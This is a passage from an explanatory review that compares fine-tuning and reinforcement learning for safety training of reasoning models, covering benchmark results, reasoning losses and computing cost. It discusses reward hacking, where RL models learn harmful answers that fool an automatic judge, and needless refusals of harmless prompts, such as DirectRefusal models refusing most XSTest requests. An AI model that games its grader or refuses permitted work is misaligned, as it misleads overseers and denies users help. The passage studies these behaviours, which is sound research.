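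The correction reduces progress on safety. In this example, the squared length of the safety direction falls from 25 to 20. If $g_s$ pointed exactly opposite to $g_r$, the correction would remove $g_s$ entirely. To limit this loss, SAVeR² scores a pool of reasoning problems by how strongly each one conflicts with the safety update and trains on those that conflict least. This preserves more of the safety update, but it gives the reasoning problems most at risk from safety training the least influence on the correction.

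The guarantee has other limits. It concerns an infinitesimally small step, and real steps have a size. If the learning rate at step $t$ is $\eta_t$, Sun and colleagues prove that the total loss in reasoning is at most

$$\frac{L}{2}\sum_t \eta_t^2\,\|\tilde g_s^t+\beta g_r^t\|^2,$$

where $L$ measures how sharply the reasoning gradient can change and $\beta$ is the weight on reasoning. Small learning rates keep this bound low. The proof covers reasoning as the training problems measure it, and other skills can still suffer.

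Coding tests on the 7-billion-parameter model show such a loss. The model solved 39.8% of LiveCodeBench's 166 programming problems before safety training and 33.7% after SAVeR², a drop of ten problems. Without the correction it solved 32.5%, only two problems fewer than with it. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, it scored 92.8% before training, 93.1% after SAVeR² and 90.6% without the correction. The correction seems to have preserved mathematical ability but recovered little of the loss in programming.

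The model also analysed risks better with the correction. Its combined score for traces and answers on Zheng and colleagues' benchmark was 78.0 with the correction and 68.7 without it. This may be because identifying every risk in a request draws on general reasoning.

Sun and colleagues also applied SAVeR² to the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. The share of safe answers on that benchmark rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, and the share of traces that identified every risk rose from 38.0% to 73.0%. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

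### On-policy self-distillation

On-policy self-distillation gives a target for every token, as fine-tuning does, but applies it to text the model has just written, as RL does. It uses the same model in two roles. The student gets only the user's prompt and writes a response. The teacher gets the same prompt plus extra text, such as a safety policy or a statement that the request is harmful. At each position in the student's response, the teacher computes how likely each possible next token is, given the extra text.

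Training then brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. One common objective is to minimise

$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<t})\big),$$

where $y$ is the student's response, $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $c$ is the extra text.

Suppose the student has just written that the user may be a security tester. It then gives an 80% probability to a token that continues towards the plan and 20% to one that starts to question the excuse. The teacher, whose input identifies the request as harmful, gives 10% to the first token and 90% to the second. The divergence at this position is $0.8\ln 8+0.2\ln(0.2/0.9)\approx1.36$, so training makes the student more likely to question the excuse at the point where its reasoning went wrong.

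The method also works when every response is unsafe, because it compares the student with the teacher rather than comparing rollouts with each other. Self-distillation lets the student practise recovering from its own errors, which ThinkSafe's examples rarely show because the instructed model has usually avoided the mistake from the start.

How well this works depends on how much the extra text changes the teacher's behaviour. If the teacher also accepts the security-tester excuse when it appears in the trace, the teacher's probabilities will nearly match the student's, and the student will learn little. Small models that still comply with harmful requests when instructed to refuse are poor teachers for the same reason. A developer can test this before training by inserting common excuses into traces and checking whether the instructed model rejects them.

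## Which method reduces harmful answers more: head-to-head results

In *Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models*, Parmar and Govindarajulu (2025) made an early argument for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They argued that RL is prone to reward hacking, because a model can learn to give answers that earn the reward but are still partly harmful, and that SFT generalises better to new harmful requests, because developers can include many kinds of request in the dataset. They recommended using SFT first, then RL.

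Both claims are hypotheses, since the paper reports no experiment that tests them. Its main example is DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek trained with both methods, so R1's faults don't show which method is worse. Much of the criticism concerns fixed rules that reward correct answers and tidy formatting. A judge model that scores safety can be wrong too, but it at least measures harm.

In later experiments, neither method consistently reduces harmful answers more. RL does slightly better when both methods use the same prompts and DeepSeek-R1 writes the SFT examples. When the model being trained writes its own SFT examples, SFT does much better than ordinary GRPO on Qwen3 models but worse than GRPO on two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

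### The same prompts for both methods

Jia and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B on the STAR-1 prompts in two ways. For SFT, the models imitated responses R1 had written. For RL, they wrote their own responses, and Skywork-Reward-V2, a general reward model, scored the trace and answer together. The researchers also tried two other SFT datasets and contrastive pivot optimization (CPO), a preference method that trains on pairs of safe and unsafe reasoning. Higher scores are safer.

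| Training | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B: AttaQ | AIR-Bench | Qwen3-8B: AttaQ | AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| CPO on R2D-R1 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| RL on STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

RL has the best score in every column, but on AttaQ its lead over SFT on STAR-1 is only 0.02 to 0.03. The choice of SFT dataset matters far more. On the 7-billion-parameter model, changing the dataset from SafeChain to STAR-1 raises the AttaQ score by 0.39.

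The lead on AIR-Bench is larger, at 0.07 for both models. If the test used all 5,694 prompts, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.01, so chance in the selection of prompts is unlikely to explain it. Chance variation between training runs is harder to rule out, because changing the random seed can produce a noticeably different model and the paper gives only one score per setting.

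AIR-Bench scores also depend on whether GPT-4o judged each response to be a refusal, so a model that refused everything would score 1.00. Jia and colleagues list no test of over-refusal. The STAR-1 prompts are harmful, so neither method trained the models to answer harmless ones. In the TARS experiments, RL under similar conditions taught a model to refuse harmless requests. Some of RL's lead on AIR-Bench could therefore come from a greater tendency to refuse any request.

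AttaQ has a different weakness, which is that a reward model grades its answers and the RL run had already trained the model to score well on another reward model. If both reward models give higher scores to the same style of answer, RL's AttaQ result partly reflects style. This can't explain the AIR-Bench result, though, because GPT-4o checked those answers for refusals.

The SFT runs may also have been too short. Jia and colleagues made five passes through the data in batches of 256, which comes to about 20 updates, half as many as the STAR-1 team made.

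CPO and one of the SFT runs used the same dataset, R2D-R1. CPO did as well as SFT or better in all four columns, and on Qwen3-8B it scored 0.55 on AIR-Bench, compared with 0.43 for SFT. Like RL, CPO learns from bad responses, which might account for part of RL's advantage, though this experiment doesn't isolate that effect.

The pattern was similar on IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny, where STAR-1 had raised the AttaQ score by only 0.02. Jia and colleagues report an average gain of more than 0.05 for RL, but do not say whether they measured it from the untrained model or the fine-tuned one. On Qwen3-8B, SFT lowered the AIR-Bench score for defamation, and RL scored highest in nearly every category.

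Jia and colleagues also looked for a difference in how the models reason. They took passages in which the untrained 7-billion-parameter model reconsiders, marked by words such as "wait" and "but", and fed them to the untrained, SFT and RL versions. On AttaQ prompts, the average entropy at those words was 0.24 bits before training, 0.12 after SFT and 0.09 after RL. They conclude that RL suppresses unsafe exploration, but entropy measures how certain a model is, so a model certain to comply with a harmful request would also score low. SFT also produced most of the drop seen with RL.

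### Ordinary GRPO against STAR-1 and ThinkSafe

Chen and colleagues tested more models and did measure over-refusal. For each model, the table gives the average error over the three harm benchmarks and XSTest, then the average without XSTest. Lower is better for both.

| Starting model | No safety training | GRPO | SFT on STAR-1 | SFT with ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6% / 29.8% | 24.9% / 33.0% | 20.4% / 24.9% | 5.1% / 5.8% |
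| Qwen3-8B | 19.6% / 26.0% | 15.5% / 20.0% | 15.4% / 18.3% | 4.5% / 5.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 43.7% / 57.9% | 24.7% / 30.8% | 38.0% / 49.9% | 29.5% / 39.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 39.1% / 52.0% | 16.1% / 13.0% | 13.6% / 14.1% | 19.1% / 24.9% |

ThinkSafe performs much better than GRPO on both Qwen3 models, but GRPO performs better on both distilled models. STAR-1 has a lower average error than GRPO on three of the four models, though two of those three results are fragile.

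The two methods tie on Qwen3-8B. The gap between them is 0.08 percentage points, which is as much as a single harmful answer to one of StrongREJECT's 313 requests would change the average.

On Qwen3-4B, STAR-1 has a lower average error than GRPO only because of StrongREJECT, where GRPO gave harmful answers to 31.95% of requests and STAR-1 to 5.75%. GRPO did slightly better on HarmBench and WildJailbreak and refused fewer harmless prompts. The untrained model's StrongREJECT rate was 8.31%, so GRPO nearly quadrupled it. This is odd enough to need a second run, because GRPO lowered the rate of harmful answers on the other two harm benchmarks and, on Qwen3-8B, on StrongREJECT as well. If the StrongREJECT rate had stayed at 8.31%, GRPO's average error would have been 19.0%, lower than STAR-1's.

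One possible reason GRPO does so much better on the distilled models is that their rollouts give it more to compare. Qwen3 models already refuse most plain harmful requests, and they may answer the remaining ones almost every time, so all the rollouts in a group would be unsafe. A distilled model with little safety training may be less consistent and produce more groups with both safe and unsafe rollouts. Counting these mixed groups for each starting model would test this explanation.

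The distilled models could refuse when instructed to, but ThinkSafe's fine-tuning on those refusals didn't make them refuse reliably without the instruction. Lee and colleagues report that the guard rejected only 2.9% of the instructed refusals from the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.5% of those from the 8-billion-parameter model, so a shortage of safe examples doesn't explain ThinkSafe's weaker results on these models.

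Training on another model's refusals reduced harmful answers more than training on the model's own. When Lee and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on refusals that Qwen3-8B had written, they recorded a safety gain of 25.3%. The model's own refusals had lowered its average error by 14.3 percentage points. If the 25.3% is also in percentage points, the Qwen3-8B refusals brought the average error down to about 18.4%, compared with 24.7% for GRPO, which would reverse GRPO's advantage over fine-tuning on this model. The smaller distilled model's average error fell by 14.3 points with Qwen3-1.7B's refusals and by 8.0 with its own. However, training on another model's refusals also damaged reasoning.

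GRPO's losses to ThinkSafe on Qwen3 also depend on the training recipe. Chen and colleagues' strong KL penalty and entropy bonus may have weakened GRPO's results, and on Qwen3-8B their rollout filtering alone brought it close to ThinkSafe. The table therefore shows that ThinkSafe beats one plain version of GRPO on these models, but it is much weaker evidence about RL in general.

### The same prompts and the same guard model

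Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with GRPO on Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in the family. Both methods used LoRA with the same prompts and optimiser settings. Llama-Guard-3 filtered ThinkSafe's examples and supplied GRPO's safety reward, which was the probability it gave to "safe" rather than "unsafe". The average error fell from 48.2% before training to 37.0% with GRPO and 29.7% with ThinkSafe.

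Llama-Guard-3 also scored the harmful-response tests. This overlap should have helped GRPO at least as much as ThinkSafe, because RL can adapt to a grader's blind spots over thousands of attempts, while a filter only accepts or rejects finished examples. The shared judge is therefore unlikely to explain ThinkSafe's win.

Over-refusal might explain part of the gap. The guard's reward doesn't encourage a model to answer harmless prompts, since a needless refusal is also safe. However, if GRPO's harmful-response rates had matched ThinkSafe's, GRPO would have had to refuse about 36% of harmless XSTest prompts, compared with ThinkSafe's 6.4%, to reach an average of 37.0%.

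A third method in the same test, on-policy self-distillation, helps explain the difference between ThinkSafe and GRPO. It trains on fresh responses, as RL does, and had an average error of 28.9%, almost the same as ThinkSafe's. So training on old examples rather than fresh ones did little to raise ThinkSafe's error here. Both ThinkSafe and self-distillation use the refusal instruction and have a target for every token, while GRPO has neither. GRPO relied on sampling refusals from a model that gave harmful answers to two-thirds of StrongREJECT requests.

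The comparison may have put GRPO at a disadvantage, because Lee and colleagues reused the learning rate and batch size from their SFT runs. If the batch size of eight counts rollouts, each GRPO update was based on a single prompt, which would make training noisy. Tuning GRPO separately might have narrowed the gap.

### How an average can choose the winner

Write $h$ for the mean of the three harmful-response rates and $o$ for the over-refusal rate. The average error is

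$$E=\frac{3h+o}{4}.$$

A method that lowers $h$ by one point loses its advantage if it raises $o$ by three. DirectRefusal, which trains models on one fixed sentence and a refusal, is an example. On Qwen3-4B it lowered the harmful-response rate on all three benchmarks, from 38.2% to 33.1% on HarmBench, from 8.3% to 3.2% on StrongREJECT and from 43.0% to 36.2% on WildJailbreak. But average error rose from 22.6% to 26.1% because the model refused 32.0% of harmless prompts, up from 0.8%. This would be an improvement only for someone who cares more about reducing harmful answers than about keeping the assistant usable.

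The choice between GRPO and STAR-1 on R1-Distill-Llama-8B also depends on how much weight over-refusal gets. GRPO gave fewer harmful answers (13.0% against 14.1%), but it refused more harmless prompts (25.6% against 12.0%). STAR-1 has the lower average error when over-refusal counts for 25% of the total, and GRPO would have the lower error only if that weight were less than about 8%. Few developers would choose such a low weight for a general assistant, but it might suit a model that handles only high-risk requests.

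An average can also give extra weight to one kind of test. Sun and colleagues compared STAR-1 with GRPO and PPO on three DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models and averaged eight safety scores. Three of the eight come from StrongREJECT, plain and with two kinds of jailbreak. Another is the share of reasoning traces that identify every risk in the request, and a fifth is a combined score that includes that share. The table below gives the published average and one recalculated without these two trace-based scores. Higher is safer.

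| Model size | Scores averaged | STAR-1 | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | All eight | 78.2 | 79.2 | 78.0 |
| | Without the two trace scores | 93.1 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| 7 billion | All eight | 82.8 | 78.6 | 83.5 |
| | Without the two trace scores | 93.8 | 94.2 | 94.5 |
| 14 billion | All eight | 87.2 | 82.1 | 75.9 |
| | Without the two trace scores | 95.8 | 94.2 | 95.8 |

On the largest model, STAR-1 leads PPO by 11 points in the published average, but the two are level when the trace scores are excluded. On the 7-billion-parameter model, excluding them moves GRPO from four points behind STAR-1 to slightly ahead. Most of the apparent difference between SFT and RL in this study therefore reflects how thoroughly the models analyse risk in their traces, rather than how often they give harmful answers. That difference may still matter to a developer who publishes traces.

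The RL methods also differ greatly. On the 7-billion-parameter model, PPO's published average was 83.5, while Alpha-Align, an RL method designed for safety, averaged 67.8. STAR-1's 82.8 falls between them, so a study comparing STAR-1 with PPO would reach the opposite conclusion from one comparing it with Alpha-Align.

### Baselines that change from paper to paper

After training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on STAR-1, Lee and colleagues got a harmful-response rate of 47.9% on StrongREJECT, while In and colleagues got 9.0% and Sun and colleagues got 1.0%. Whether STAR-1 or GRPO has the lower rate depends on which of these figures is used. Chen and colleagues' table lists 24.0% for GRPO and 47.9% for STAR-1, whereas Sun and colleagues' table lists 8.0% for GRPO and 1.0% for STAR-1.

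Part of the reason is probably that Lee and colleagues used LoRA, which may limit what a model learns from only 1,000 examples. Chen and colleagues used the same LoRA settings for GRPO, but the restriction may have mattered less there because the runs were longer. They lasted 4,500 steps and used ThinkSafe's training prompts, which come from SafeChain's set of 40,000.

The amount of training data alone can reverse a result. On Qwen3-8B, SafePath does worse than GRPO when SafePath is trained on its original 400 examples (20.7% against 15.5%), but better when it is trained on ThinkSafe's larger set of prompts (11.5%).

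Papers report different scores for the same model even before safety training. On the same 313 StrongREJECT requests, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave harmful answers 47.9% of the time according to Sun and colleagues, 63.6% according to Lee and colleagues, and 73.5% according to In and colleagues. Different judges, sampling settings and length limits could all contribute. The 26-point spread is larger than most of the differences between SFT and RL, so comparing an SFT result from one paper with an RL result from another is close to meaningless.

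Chen and colleagues almost certainly copied part of their main table from Lee and colleagues, although they don't say so. The table's 112 safety figures for the untrained models, STAR-1, ThinkSafe and four other SFT methods all match Lee and colleagues' tables to the last digit. Both teams sampled responses at random, so new tests would almost never reproduce every figure. Reusing published results saves computing time, and the two teams used the same benchmarks, guard model and LoRA settings. But Chen and colleagues' SFT figures don't independently confirm Lee and colleagues' results, and any difference in how the two teams ran their tests will look like a difference between SFT and RL.

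A separate check on Qwen3-8B is more informative, because Chen and colleagues had GPT-6 and human annotators judge the methods too. GRPO and STAR-1 changed places depending on the judge:

| Judge | GRPO | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3 | 15.52% | 15.44% | 4.50% |
| GPT-6 | 16.45% | 17.31% | 5.31% |
| Human annotators | 16.78% | 16.54% | 4.89% |

ThinkSafe's lead of about 11 points holds under all three judges, making it the most reliable result in the comparison. The other two methods are too close to rank.

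These figures also provide a weak test of Parmar and Govindarajulu's claim about reward hacking. If GRPO had learned to produce harmful answers that look safe to an automatic judge, its error should rise more than STAR-1's when people do the judging. GRPO's error rose by 1.3 points and STAR-1's by 1.1. A stronger test would compare human judgements with scores from the reward model used in training, because that is the model GRPO could have learned to exploit.

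### What a fair comparison must hold equal

A fair comparison of SFT and RL should use the same starting model and the same prompts, including the harmless ones, whose number can change both the harmful-response rate and over-refusal. The same judge should also select the SFT examples and supply the RL reward. If GPT-4o selects the examples and a weaker model supplies the reward, the experiment compares two judges as well as two training methods. A different judge should score the tests.

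Tuning is harder to equalise because SFT and RL need different learning rates and run lengths, so identical settings can put one of them at a disadvantage. A better rule is to give each method the same number of trial runs, choose its best settings on a separate set of prompts, and repeat the final run with several random seeds. The results should list harmful responses and over-refusal separately so readers can decide how much each matters.

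None of the comparisons above meets all these conditions. Jia and colleagues matched the prompts and used separate judges for the tests, but R1 and GPT-4o shaped the SFT examples, while Skywork-Reward-V2 shaped the RL run. Lee and colleagues matched the prompts and the guard model, but they used only one very small model and did not tune GRPO separately.

In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a design that comes closer in some respects. They trained SFT and RL baselines on the same 5,000 prompts and averaged the results over three runs. The prompts were 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems. Their RL baseline was DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards a prompt when its rollouts all score badly or all score well.

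The study's main purpose was to test RECAP, an addition to RL. RECAP starts the rollout with unsafe reasoning from another model for some harmful prompts, and with reasoning that leads towards a refusal for some harmless ones. The model continues from there and gets a high reward only if it abandons the flawed reasoning and gives a suitable answer. Training updates the model only on the tokens it wrote itself.

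RECAP gives the model practice at noticing halfway through a trace that its reasoning has gone wrong, a situation it may rarely reach on its own. Peng and colleagues report that RECAP improved safety on plain harmful requests by an average of 12.3% over ordinary DAPO with the same prompts. In Jia and colleagues' experiment, RL beat SFT on AttaQ by about 3% to 4%. The benchmarks differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that how a developer runs RL can matter more than whether they use it.

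## What each method costs in reasoning, needless refusals, computing and data

When SFT and RL reduce harmful answers by similar amounts, the choice between them can depend on their side effects and the resources they need. Safety training can weaken a model's reasoning and make it refuse harmless requests, and it takes computing time and human work.

### Reasoning ability

The term "safety tax" comes from *Safety Tax*, a 2025 paper by Tiansheng Huang and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on 1,000 examples from either SafeChain or their own DirectRefusal set. They tested it on AIME24 (30 competition mathematics problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH-500.

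| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen chat model that s1.1-32B came from | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% |
| After SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model less accurate than the chat model from which it had learned to reason.

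These losses are probably near the top of the range. The learning rate was $5\times10^{-5}$, ten times the rate that Zhang and colleagues found best, and the training data contained no harmless prompts. Training also made five passes through 1,000 examples with the same one-sentence reasoning trace, which gave the model a lot of practice at answering without reasoning. When Lee and colleagues trained on DirectRefusal with LoRA, average reasoning accuracy fell by 4.7 points on R1-Distill-Llama-8B and rose by 1.9 on Qwen3-8B. *Safety Tax* tested only SFT, so its results don't show whether RL would cause smaller losses.

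Jia and colleagues did compare the two. In the table below, each average covers AIME24, AIME25, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA.

| Training | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B: AIME24 | Average | Qwen3-8B: AIME24 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 46.30% | 54.5% | 74.22% | 67.7% |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 39.64% | 50.6% | 60.05% | 59.9% |
| SFT on SafeChain | 42.60% | 52.7% | 67.60% | 64.7% |
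| SFT on STAR-1 | 46.88% | 54.5% | 74.69% | 68.1% |
| RL on STAR-1 prompts | 49.53% | 55.9% | 75.16% | 68.5% |

RL kept or raised seven of the eight individual scores. The exception was Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, which fell from 59.53% to 58.33% with RL but rose slightly with SFT on STAR-1. The gains from RL are small. On AIME24, an extra 3.2 percentage points is about one more problem solved out of 30.

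The effect of SFT depended on the dataset. STAR-1 did not lower either model's average score, whereas R2D-R1 lowered Qwen3-8B's by nearly eight points. Jia and colleagues had already limited the R2D-R1 and SafeChain runs to one pass because longer training did more damage.

RL can also impose a tax. Chen and colleagues list these average accuracies on AIME24, MATH-500, GPQA and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

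| Starting model | No safety training | GRPO | SFT on STAR-1 | SFT with ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.47% | 75.70% | 74.62% | 77.18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.08% | 78.07% | 78.59% | 78.42% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 69.18% | 67.53% | 68.19% | 69.61% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 67.68% | 63.33% | 64.51% | 67.57% |

On R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GRPO lowered average accuracy by 4.35 points, more than STAR-1 did. Most of the drop came from AIME24, where accuracy fell from 47.50% to 37.92%. SFT can raise accuracy as well as lower it. The largest gain in Lee and colleagues' tests was 3.5 points, with ThinkSafe on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

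The apparent gains on Qwen3-8B may come from the way the model was tested before safety training. It scored 50.69% on GPQA before training and between 57.8% and 61.3% after every kind of safety training, including 59.41% after DirectRefusal, which teaches no science. Jia and colleagues got 59.53% from the model without safety training. The lower score may reflect something other than reasoning, such as the format of the model's answers. With Jia and colleagues' GPQA score, the model's average before training would be 78.3%, and GRPO's 78.07% would be no improvement.

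Both studies applied RL to R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, but with different algorithms, rewards and regularisation. The average reasoning score rose by 1.4 points in one study and fell by 1.65 in Chen and colleagues' study. Their strong entropy bonus may have caused the drop, since it rewards variety in mathematical reasoning as well as in refusals. However, their own method, Beacon, used the same bonus and scored 70.50%. Beacon also keeps the model close to its original behaviour on harmless prompts, which may protect its reasoning.

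### Why fine-tuning can damage reasoning

One cause of the loss in reasoning accuracy is a mismatch between the training examples and the model. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on refusals written by R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model of about the same size, and its average reasoning accuracy fell by 22.6 points. When they trained it on its own refusals, accuracy fell by only 0.5 points. The problem also affects larger models. SafeChain lowered the averages of Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B by about three points each.

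Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, argue that fixed examples cause a second loss even when the model wrote them. SFT changes the probability of every token in an example, but only a few tokens determine whether the model complies. To find those tokens, they compared Qwen3-0.6B's token probabilities with and without a safety instruction, using its responses to 500 harmful prompts. The probabilities differed most in the first ten tokens, especially at openers such as "Sure" and "Here", and much less after about the thirtieth.

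On-policy self-distillation concentrates on those tokens because its loss is close to zero wherever the instructed and uninstructed models agree. Fu and colleagues report that it balanced safety and reasoning better than SFT on all five models they tested. The largest gains were 8.85 points on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 5.49 on Qwen3-0.6B.

The token measurements show where the safety correction is needed, but not that changing the other tokens harms reasoning. In Lee and colleagues' tests, ThinkSafe's largest reasoning loss on any of seven models was one point, so changing those other tokens could explain only a small loss. Those runs used LoRA, though, while Fu and colleagues updated all the parameters, which could make the loss larger.

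### Uncertainty at words such as "wait"

Jia and colleagues propose a different explanation, based on how uncertain a model is when it might change course. They repeated their entropy measurement at words such as "wait" and "but", this time on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's reasoning about AIME24 problems.

| Version | Entropy on AIME24 | Equally likely tokens with the same entropy | AIME24 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
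| Untrained | 3.12 bits | 8.7 | 46.30% |
| RL | 3.00 bits | 8.0 | 49.53% |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 2.73 bits | 6.6 | 46.88% |

One argument is that a model needs to try several approaches to solve hard problems. SFT makes the model commit to one too early, while RL preserves most of its tendency to explore.

The accuracy figures don't fit this well. SFT lowered entropy the most, yet accuracy on the same problems rose slightly. The untrained version had the highest entropy and the lowest accuracy. SFT did lower the GPQA-Diamond score, from 49.24% to 47.54%, but the researchers didn't measure entropy on those questions.

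Even a perfect match across three versions of one model would be weak evidence of a cause. Training could change entropy and accuracy separately, and lower entropy can mean that a model has become better at choosing the next step. Entropy was also measured on text that the untrained model wrote, so the measurement may miss what the versions do in their own reasoning. The R2D-R1 and SafeChain models would be a better test, because their accuracy did fall. If their entropy fell no further than STAR-1's, the explanation would be doubtful.

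### Needless refusals

Both SFT and RL can make a model refuse harmless requests. The table shows the share of harmless XSTest prompts that models refused in tests by Lee and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| DirectRefusal (SFT) | 32.0% | 37.6% | 43.6% | 50.0% |
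| STAR-1 (SFT) | 6.8% | 6.8% | 2.4% | 12.0% |
| ThinkSafe (SFT) | 2.8% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| GRPO (RL) | 0.8% | 2.0% | 6.4% | 25.6% |
| Beacon (RL with reference answers) | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

DirectRefusal did even worse on the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, which refused 83.6% of the harmless prompts. Size helps, but Qwen3-32B still refused 39.2%. A low rate can also mean that a model refuses too little. After SafeChain, Qwen3-0.6B refused no harmless prompts, but it also answered most harmful ones.

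In SFT, adding harmless examples usually fixes needless refusals, although the number needed varies. When Kim and colleagues changed the share of harmful prompts in training, their SFT models' behavior barely changed, unlike that of their RL models. But AltTrain, which also uses SFT, was very sensitive to the number of harmless examples. SFT can therefore be as adjustable as RL, depending on what the examples contain.

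In RL, a small scoring error can train the model to refuse harmless requests. Suppose a user asks how to kill (stop) a Python process. Two of four rollouts refuse and two give the correct command. The judge scores the refusals 1 for safety but the correct answers 0.95 because of the word "kill". GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so this 0.05 difference gives the refusals advantages of +1 and the answers −1.

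### Rewarding safe answers that are also useful

OpenAI's safe-completion reward, the product of a helpfulness score and a safety score, reverses that result. If the refusals score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and the answers score 1 and 0.95, the rewards are 0.1 and 0.95. The answers then have advantages of +1 and the refusals −1. Refusals that offer alternatives also earn a higher reward, so a mistaken refusal does less damage.

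Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of their o4-mini-like model, one trained on refusals and the other on safe completions. Three to five human reviewers judged each pair of responses to 2,000 ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's safety policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. The share they rated clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion model. They found its response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%; the rest were ties.

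Results were similar when an automatic grader scored responses to 620 prompts about biological risks, including some prompts that only sounded dangerous. Both versions were about equally safe, and the version with safe completions scored roughly half a point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale.

This is good evidence that the training makes safe responses more useful, but weaker evidence about needless refusals, because Yuan and colleagues report average helpfulness rather than the share of harmless prompts refused, and the gain on clearly harmless prompts was small. The training also made the model slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. A model that tries to help such users has more chances to give harmful information, though the researchers think these extra failures are mostly minor.

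Developers can teach a model without RL to give partial answers and to offer alternatives when it refuses, by including examples of both in the fine-tuning data, as OpenAI does. The advantage of RL is that it can correct the model when it refuses a harmless prompt during training.

### Computing time

Lee and colleagues timed three methods on Qwen3-0.6B, using two H100 graphics processors (GPUs):

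| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| ThinkSafe | 3.05 hours (0.45 to write the examples, 2.6 to train) |
| GRPO | 21.3 hours |
| On-policy self-distillation | 37.2 hours |

GRPO took seven times as long as ThinkSafe, and self-distillation took twelve times as long. Generating responses accounts for most of the difference. ThinkSafe generates one response to each prompt and trains on it three times, while GRPO generates eight responses every time it uses a prompt, then grades them and trains on them.

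A rough calculation shows the effect. Let $w$ be the time needed to write one response to every prompt, and $t$ the time needed to train on one response to every prompt. With three passes, ThinkSafe takes $w+3t$. With $G$ rollouts and $E$ passes, GRPO takes about

$$E\,G\,(w+t),$$

plus the time for grading. ThinkSafe's timings give $w=0.45$ hours and $t=2.6/3\approx0.87$ hours. With eight rollouts, GRPO would then need about 10.5 hours for one pass and 31.6 for three. The measured 21.3 hours falls between the two.

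Generating rollouts during training is also less efficient than generating a dataset in advance. A model generates each response one token at a time, so GPUs work most efficiently when they generate many responses at once. ThinkSafe can generate its whole dataset this way, but RL can generate only a small batch before each model update and often has to wait for the longest response to finish.

Self-distillation was slower still, even though Lee and colleagues limited its responses to 4,096 tokens. The teacher must compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. The researchers also wrote their own training program, and a better-optimised one might be faster.

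The sevenfold ratio comes from one small model and one set of choices, so it is not a reliable way to estimate training time for a 32-billion-parameter model. Halving the number of rollouts would roughly halve GRPO's time. If writing were ten times slower relative to training, as it might be with much longer traces, the formula's ratio for a single GRPO pass would rise from about 3.5 to 6. Larger models may also need several GPUs to hold their parameters, which affects writing and training differently. RL will still usually take longer because it repeats work that SFT does once.

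In other runs, the amount of data made a large difference to the computing needed. *Safety Tax* fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 ready-made examples in 10 to 15 minutes on eight H200s, or at most two GPU-hours. ThinkSafe used about six GPU-hours on a model one-fiftieth of that size because it had up to 40,000 examples. Kim and colleagues' RL runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model took 5 to 10 hours on four A6000s, or 20 to 40 GPU-hours, though the A6000 is much slower than the H200. Chen and colleagues' runs were far bigger, with 4,500 steps of 72 rollouts, or 324,000 responses.

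The short SFT times don't include the work of making the examples. STAR-1's 1,000 examples came from about 41,000 responses by the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. Anyone who downloads the finished dataset can skip that work, but a developer with a different safety policy would have to repeat it.

### Data and labour

RL doesn't require producing example answers, except for any warm-up, but preparing the prompts still takes work. Kim and colleagues had to label each prompt as harmful or harmless, and they found 800 of the harmful ones by attacking their own model.

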